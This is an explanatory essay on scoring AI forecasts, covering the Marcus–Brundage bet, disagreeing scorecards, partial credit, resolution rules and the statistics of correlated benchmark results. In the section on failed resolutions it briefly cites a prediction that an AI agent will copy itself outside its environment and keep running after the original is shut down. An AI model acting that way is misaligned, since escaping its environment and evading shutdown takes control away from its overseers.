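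Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) offered Elon Musk a $500,000 bet in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*, after he said he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029.

### The Marcus and Brundage bet

On 30 December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They set out the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027; otherwise Marcus wins. The loser gives money to a charity of the winner's choice, $2,000 if Marcus loses and $20,000 if Brundage loses.

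A panel of judges that both men accept will decide the outcome. A task counts if AI could do it at a modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has tried. Some tailoring is allowed, but not ten completely separate systems. The judges have not ruled, so the second column is an estimate.

| Task | Likely standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh and summarise it accurately without spoilers | Uncertain |
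| Answer questions about new novels that go beyond the literal text | Probably feasible |
| Write obituaries of *New York Times* quality without inventing facts | Probably feasible |
| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours | Uncertain, because of "almost any" |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Probably feasible |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Length feasible, "bug-free" doubtful |
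| Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction | Not shown |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Not shown |
| Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries | Disputed |
| Turn written mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check | Probably feasible |

AI must write the books and screenplays and make the discoveries with little or no human involvement. Even if it manages the other seven tasks, Brundage needs one of these three to win. His best chance may be the discoveries, but Marcus could argue that proving an old conjecture doesn't shift a paradigm. If each of the other seven tasks were 90% likely, independently of the rest, the chance of AI managing all seven would be only 48%. Brundage could therefore easily lose even if he is right that AI has improved enormously.

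The odds would suit someone who thought Brundage had more than a 91% chance of winning, but Marcus asked readers not to infer his beliefs from them. Both men also promised to donate their full amounts whoever wins, so the result decides only who chooses the charities. In January 2025, the 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance. That forecast predates the mathematics results, which should have improved Brundage's chances somewhat.

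### What would count against slow change

In the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they consider the median outcome and give no probabilities. The main timescale they give is "decades". They would clearly be wrong if AI transformed the economy by 2035, but they have not named a year by which it must do so for them to be right.

Kapoor and others came closer to giving a date in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), an essay they wrote with members of the AI Futures Project. According to an AI-generated abstract, they expect AI to keep failing at routine real-world tasks through at least 2029, even as its economic impact becomes comparable to the internet's. Both sides could accept this because Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2030 when the essay came out. The AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, so the 2029 date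 is a more useful test than it was then.

New models can't settle the argument. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor discuss the charge that their view is almost a tautology, and they tell readers that disappointment with GPT-5 is not a reason to adopt it. By the same reasoning, an impressive model would not refute it. Slow effects don't prove it either. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply by the blogger oliviahelens, accepts that effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies.

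Productivity could provide a clearer test. The median economist in the Karger survey expected total factor productivity to grow by 1.2% a year in 2025–29, or 2% with rapid AI progress. Several years well above 2%, spread across many industries, would be strong evidence that adoption is faster than economists think. It would also be strong evidence if hospitals, banks and courts quickly handed important decisions to AI. In June 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor published an essay, listed in *At a glance*, arguing that AI won't replace software engineers, so a collapse in programmers' employment would also be evidence against their view. And if agents began to produce open-ended research that expert reviewers accepted, Kapoor and colleagues would lose their main evidence for a gap in capability.

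Other sceptics have written more exact tests. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* requires a robot that can empty an ordinary dishwasher into a cabinet without breaking anything, in less than 120% of the time an average human takes. It also requires Tesla's self-driving system to make fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles. The offer includes the option of a series of two-year contracts, because a distant payout gives people little incentive to bet carefully.

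## Why scorecards disagree, and how claims of arrival get settled

People who score AI forecasts have reached nearly opposite verdicts on the same few years. In October 2026 Todd reviewed the previous eighteen months and found that almost everyone had expected too little progress. By September the AI Forecast Ledger, a website that grades public predictions, had counted one hit among five settled claims, and all four misses were claims that AI would advance faster than it did. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, scored its own ten predictions from 2025 as two hits, five partial hits and three misses. Marcus, in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026*, counted sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct.

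These verdicts are compatible, because the scorers graded different claims under different rules.

### Which claims get graded

The AI Forecast Ledger collects "the loudest public predictions about AI", and a prediction usually has to be bold to attract that much attention. Its four misses are Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 claim about radiologists, Dario Amodei's about code, Elon Musk's about AI smarter than any human, and Sam Altman's about agents joining the workforce. Todd mostly scored numbers that researchers and panelists gave when asked, and people answering a request have less reason to name a dramatic date.

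A ledger's score depends on whose forecasts it tracks. The ledger's only hit is Eliezer Yudkowsky's bet against the AI researcher Paul Christiano that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave that result a 2.3% probability, so a ledger that tracked them would have recorded a miss.

The form of a claim also affects how it is scored. Todd's FrontierMath forecast of 32% for the end of 2026 was much too low, since AI had already reached 40% a year earlier. But if a chief executive had announced that AI would score *at least* 32% by the end of 2026, the claim would have gone into a ledger as a hit. A list of claims that AI will do something by a certain date can expose forecasts that are too high, but it counts forecasts that are too low as correct. Marcus's list has the opposite weakness. He counts it in his favour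 that language models are still unreliable and that few AI companies make a profit, but a forecaster who expects existing problems to continue will be right in most years.

The *State of AI Report* graded claims about other subjects. *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists the report's three misses, which were that AI agents would make more than 5% of a major retailer's online sales, that a video game generated in real time would top the streaming site Twitch, and that "AI neutrality" would become a foreign-policy doctrine. These misses don't contradict Todd, who wrote mainly about test scores, mathematics and revenue. Todd also notes that he and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on growth and employment by now.

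Five settled claims are also a very small sample. If bold predictions came true half the time, a list of five would still have at most one hit about 19% of the time. The ledger lists three of its six open claims as on track. If those three come true before any of the others settle, its hit rate will rise from 20% to 50%.

The verdict can also depend on when the forecasts are scored. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* scored the 2016 survey of AI researchers soon after ChatGPT came out and judged their forecasts "just right" overall. The survey's largest errors, about advanced mathematics, became visible only in 2025 and 2026.

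### Deadlines and partial credit

In 2018 the *State of AI Report* predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. A year later it graded this a miss, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. A 2023 prediction that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model also came true only after its deadline. The State of AI Report (2026) defends counting both as misses, arguing that it must be possible for a forecast to be wrong about timing.

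Other scorers are more forgiving of late events. If a forecaster gives an event twelve months and it takes eighteen, a strict ledger records a miss. Todd's rule of thumb for company leaders, which allows up to three times as long as they said, would count the same forecast as good enough. The AI Futures Project would record a pace of 12 ÷ 18, or 0.67. Todd calls *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts because events have moved at 70% to 90% of its pace, but a ledger that listed its dated predictions one by one would mark many as missed.

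Partial credit has an even larger effect on the *State of AI Report*, which has graded 69 predictions since 2018.

| How partial hits count | Ten predictions from 2025 | All 69 predictions |
|---|---|---|
| As misses | 20% | 48% |
| As half a hit | 45% | 57% |
| As hits | 70% | 67% |

Under strict counting, the 2025 predictions scored 20%, which is by far the report's worst result and the same as the ledger's one in five. With full credit for partial hits, they scored the same as those of the two previous years.

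Most of the partial hits were predictions with more than one condition. The report predicted that opposition to data centres would sweep the United States and sway some of the 2026 elections. Opposition did become a campaign issue, but the report came out on 8 October, before the November elections, so its author could not yet judge whether it had swayed any of them. The report also predicted that an attack using deepfakes or AI agents would trigger the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the United Nations. AI risks reached the Security Council in September, but there is no evidence that an attack prompted the debate, so a stricter grader could call that prediction a miss.

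We should expect partial results from predictions with several conditions. If a forecast has two independent conditions, each 60% likely, there is a 36% chance that both come true, a 48% chance that exactly one does, and a 16% chance that neither does.

The two full hits are also open to dispute. The first was a prediction that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the leading American ones on a major leaderboard. The report counted it because the model Kimi K3 led one board, for web development, but acknowledged that the model did not lead overall. The second was a prediction that a major laboratory would release its best models openly to win over the American government. Several companies did release or promise open models, but their published reasons don't show that they did so to win over the government. If a reader downgraded both to partial hits, the half-credit score would fall from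 45% to 35%.

A hit rate also means little without some idea of how difficult the predictions were. The *State of AI Report* favors unlikely, specific events, and points out that predicting nothing unusual would score well without informing readers. Two hits out of ten is poor if each event was 50% likely, but about as expected if each was 20% likely. The report doesn't attach probabilities to its predictions, so nobody can tell which applies.

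### Who does the grading

*The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) grades its own predictions, and Benaich writes in it that he has invested in AI companies since 2013. The report gives a reason for each verdict and advises readers to treat the partial hits with suspicion. Metaculus' *How many State of AI Report 2020 predictions will be judged true* (2020) provides one small outside check. In late 2020, its 31 forecasters gave a median answer of four, and the authors later declared five of the eight predictions true. That is weak evidence of fair grading, because the forecasters were predicting the authors' verdicts, including any leniency they expected.

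Todd also graded his own forecasts. He had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and critics accused him of believing company hype, so a finding that almost everyone was too cautious supports his position. But he openly reports his own misses, including FrontierMath and the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro, where he had expected a best score of 23% by the end of 2026 and AI reached 53% a year early. He counts three of his five formal forecasts as within the ranges he gave, though he graded two of those three, on time horizons and revenue, before they were due at the end of 2026.

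The AI Forecast Ledger tries to remove the human grader's bias by having two AI models, DeepSeek V4 and Grok, check its verdicts without seeing each other's. This can catch a misread source but can't correct a badly chosen test. Hinton predicted that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years. The ledger tested whether AI had displaced them, and found that the number of radiologists in the United States grew by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That number is relevant to Hinton's advice that people should stop training as radiologists. But AI could outperform radiologists at reading scans while hospitals went on hiring them, perhaps to handle more scans. Testing the claim about ability would have required comparing AI's diagnoses with radiologists'.

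A loosely chosen test can also make a forecast look more accurate than it was. The AI Prophecy Index (2025) uses AI to help grade 56 predictions by Carl Shulman, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Ajeya Cotra. Aschenbrenner predicted that major technology companies would earn more than $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. The index marks this as confirmed on the evidence that the cloud businesses of Microsoft, Google and Amazon together earn over $270 billion, but much of that comes from storing files and running ordinary software.

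The same site confirms a forecast that AI investment would reach $1 trillion a year by about 2027. On a broad measure that includes software and services, spending passed that level in 2025. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies alone was about $413 billion in 2025 and is on track to exceed $700 billion in 2026, so on that measure the forecast is still open.

### One forecast, three errors

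Even when everyone agrees on the forecast and the outcome, the size of the error depends on the unit used to measure it. Todd expected a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. By September 2026 the best score was 94%.

The error is 94 − 32 = 62 percentage points. This measure is easy to understand, but it treats every point as equally hard to gain, when a point near the top of a test usually takes more improvement than one in the middle.

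Log-odds correct for this. The odds of a score p are p ÷ (1 − p), the ratio of problems solved to problems failed, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Todd's forecast of 32% gives −0.75 and the actual score of 94% gives 2.75, so the error is about 3.5 units. AI solved about 16 problems for every one it failed, while Todd expected about one for every two. The actual odds were 33 times as high as he had forecast.

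The error can also be measured in time. If Todd's forecast rises steadily in log-odds from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030, it gains about 1.06 units a year and reaches 94% in the spring of 2030, more than three and a half years after AI did. If it instead rises by the same number of percentage points each year, it reaches 94% in the autumn of 2030, about four years after AI did.

The choice of unit can change how much worse one forecast looks than another. In AI Digest's survey for 2025, the median forecast was 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, and nearly 13 points too low on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use. The two errors are almost the same size in log-odds, 0.55 and 0.57, because the SWE-bench scores were closer to 100%, where each point changes the log-odds more.

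None of these numbers shows whether Todd did well for the information he had. Someone who assumed that the best score would stay at 19%, its level when he made the forecast, would have been off by 75 points, 13 more than Todd was. His forecast of 97% for 2030 will look excellent because the best score can't fall below 94% or rise above 100%, which limits his error to three points. A scorer who looked only at 2030 would miss that he expected AI to take years longer than it did to reach 94%.

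### How a resolution can fail

A forecast resolves when somebody applies its criteria to the evidence and declares an answer. This can go wrong even if everyone acts in good faith.

The last of the *State of AI Report*'s nine predictions for the coming year reads, in full, "AGI 2027." The other eight describe events, such as an agent copying itself outside its environment and continuing to run after someone shuts down the original. Jason Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, contrasts the AGI prediction with the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, which wrote down a definition before asking for a date. Lee also notes the report's principle that a prediction with several conditions has to meet all of them. "AGI 2027" has no conditions to meet. The 2018 report predicted that deep learning would continue to dominate the discussion, with no major alternatives. The next year's report scored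 this as a partial hit and included the remark that it was "not entirely clear how to evaluate this".

Some forecasts can't be scored because the measure they depend on is dropped. AI Digest's survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of how dangerous its models were at persuading people from medium to high. The median answer was 40%. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk framework, and the organisers annulled the question. On the three remaining risk forecasts, the respondents did slightly worse than if they had answered 50% every time. The annulled question would have determined whether they beat that baseline overall. If OpenAI had kept the category and left its rating unchanged, their average Brier score over all four would have been 0.23, better than the 0.25 for answering 50%. If it had raised the rating, the average would have been 0.28.

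Annulling questions can also bias a record. Companies choose which of their own measures to keep, and might drop one because it was about to give an embarrassing result. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did so here, but if companies did this often, the remaining questions would be a misleading sample.

Tests change or stop being useful. Epoch AI first scored the OSWorld forecast of 60% against a best result of 66.3%, then corrected that result to 72.6%, which doubled the error from 6.3 points to 12.6. Some respondents predicted scores above 1.82 on RE-Bench, the research engineering test, though that is roughly the highest average its seven tasks allow. Once AI scores 94% on a test, the test can no longer show much difference between forecasters.

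The judge or maker of a test may also have an interest in the result. Sarma and colleagues report that OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Mathematicians who contributed problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Sarma and colleagues also report that Meta submitted a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to a popular leaderboard, and that it differed substantially from the public version. It is reasonable to suspect that OpenAI's access affected the o3 result, but leaked solutions explain little of AI's later success in mathematics, since open problems had no known solutions to leak.

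### Ways to settle a claim

Scorecards would disagree less if forecasters wrote precise criteria in advance, but this takes a lot of work. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, reports that a colleague knew of at least five ways to make "human-level AGI" precise. Even a technical quantity like computation per dollar is ambiguous. A forecaster has to choose the precision of the arithmetic and decide whether a multiplication followed by an addition counts as one operation or two. The price is also unclear when a chipmaker invests $1 billion in a start-up that spends $1 billion on its chips.

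Precise criteria can also measure the wrong thing. A forecast of the share of restaurant work done by machines could miss a company that designs a new kind of restaurant around what machines do well and leaves existing restaurants as they are. Similarly, portable music players gave people a new way to listen to music without automating concert halls. On Metaculus, the easier AGI question may remain open only because of its video game criterion.

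Using several overlapping indicators reduces the effect of a flaw in any one of them. Sempere recommends combining a few definitions of AGI into an index, as a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology did for other vague concepts. If AI passes three of five tests, an index with equal weights stands at 60%. An index uses more of the evidence than a single yes or no, but the choice of tests and weights can change the result, as it did in the first grading of *AI 2027*. Sarma and colleagues also point out that a system better than people in 80% of fields could be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on which fields make up the other 20%.

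A named judge can deal with cases that the rules didn't foresee. In most Metaculus competitions an algorithm applies the criteria, though Metaculus (2025) allows a panel of judges if it discloses this for the contest. In the rules for its policy tournament with RAND, Metaculus (2025) keeps the final decision and says it won't score ambiguous questions that it annuls. An outside judge is better than a forecaster grading herself, but participants have to predict both what will happen and how the judge will read the question.

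In a panel vote, like the Forecasting Research Institute's on AGI, no single member can decide the result. But a forecast of a vote is easy to mistake for a forecast of the event, as happened with the institute's "23% chance" of rapid progress.

These rules would give different answers to the same claim. Suppose a company announces in June 2027 that it has built AGI. Its system beats top professionals at almost all desk work at a reasonable price, but has never learned a video game from scratch or assembled a model car.

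| Rule | Likely result at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|
| A betting contract on the company's announcement | Yes |
| The *State of AI Report*'s "AGI 2027" | Up to the report's author |
| Metaculus's easier question | Open, until someone demonstrates the video game |
| Metaculus's harder question | Open, until someone demonstrates the model car too |
| The Forecasting Research Institute's panel | Yes, if more than half of the panelists are convinced |
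| HLMI, every task | No, because of physical work |
| World growth above 30% a year | Unknown, since the figure for 2027 comes out in 2028 |

The company and its critics could each choose a reasonable rule and declare the matter settled. A forecaster can avoid this only by naming the rule before the event. Naming two or three, and stating which takes priority if they give different results, would be better.

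### From test scores to dates

Most forecasts that can be scored today are short-range, while the ones that matter most concern events years away. Sempere gives several reasons why skill at short-range forecasting may not carry over to long-range questions. Forecasters improve by predicting, checking and adjusting, and they can't do this often with questions that take ten years to resolve. They may also pick up habits that work only over short periods, such as expecting things to change more slowly than people think.

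A forecaster who always predicts no change can look skilled for a long time. Sempere imagines a disaster that has a 2% chance of happening each year. One forecaster gives 2% every year and another gives 0%. The second has the better record until the disaster happens, which takes fifty years on average. If it happens in the fiftieth year, their total Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.98 for the first forecaster and 1.00 for the second. The logarithmic score would clearly favor the first, because it gives an infinite penalty for assigning 0% to something that happens.

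There is little evidence on the accuracy of long-range forecasts. Philip Tetlock wrote in 2015 that the accuracy of experts' geopolitical forecasts fell towards chance about five years out. A 2023 study found a more encouraging result, a Brier score of 0.07 on forecasts made 25 years ahead. That is equivalent to assigning the correct answer a probability of about 74% every time. But the questions were about things that change slowly, unlike AI.

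Skilled short-range forecasters also disagree about AI in the long run. Sempere belongs to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters who expect AI to transform the world more than the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did. The tournament had no clear winner to follow either. The Forecasting Research Institute found that its most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Members of the public were 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the typical participant.

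A long list of correct forecasts about AI may also be weaker evidence than it appears. Epoch AI notes that scores on the five tests in the 2025 survey rise and fall together from one model to the next, perhaps because they all reflect one general level of ability. A forecaster who guessed that level correctly would predict all five scores well.

If n results overlap in this way, with an average correlation of ρ between them, their average is as informative as that of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent results.

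| Average correlation | Independent results that 20 forecasts are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 |
| 0.2 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 |

Suppose a forecaster who understands AI progress is twice as likely to get each question right as one who is guessing. Twenty independent correct forecasts would then favour understanding over guessing by more than a million to one. If the forecasts have a correlation of 0.2 with each other, the twenty count as only about four independent ones, and the ratio falls to about 16 to one. The true correlation is uncertain, but at 0.2 even a thousand benchmark questions would count as no more than five independent ones.

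The same reasoning applies to misses, so Todd's list of forecasts that were too low is weaker evidence against the forecasters than its length suggests. Misses in the same direction year after year are harder to excuse. Alexander writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI every year, although their methods work well in other fields. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it solved one in September. Alexander adds that some experts see nothing to explain. If good forecasters were as likely to guess too high as too low each year, they would guess too low five years running about 3% of the time. Bad luck is therefore possible, but a shared tendency to underestimate AI is more likely.

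Correcting that habit would improve forecasts of test scores, but it might not settle the dispute about dates. Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil disagree by decades about when AI will be able to do most work, and Epoch AI traces much of this to their different views of what benchmarks show. In the 2025 survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 made bolder forecasts on FrontierMath than other respondents, but they were no more accurate across all the benchmarks.

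Disagreement about how high the scores have to go can't easily explain a gap of decades between forecasts while AI improves this fast. One person might think AI could replace most office workers once it can handle tasks that take a person a year, while another thinks it must handle a forty-year career. That is a 40-fold difference, or 5.3 doublings of the time horizon. At METR's recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, their dates would differ by only 19 months. Someone whose date is twenty years later must therefore believe either that growth will slow sharply or that the time horizon leaves out something essential. Another year of record scores would count against the first belief but would be little evidence about the second.

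Evidence of AI's practical effects has to come from outside the tests. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's observation that models become impressive as quickly as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as quickly as people with long timelines predict. Revenue is the main exception. Even *AI 2027* forecast that the largest AI company would be earning only $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Productivity statistics have yet to show a comparable change. Todd's forecast for FrontierMath was years too slow, but he correctly predicted that most of the economy would carry on as normal.
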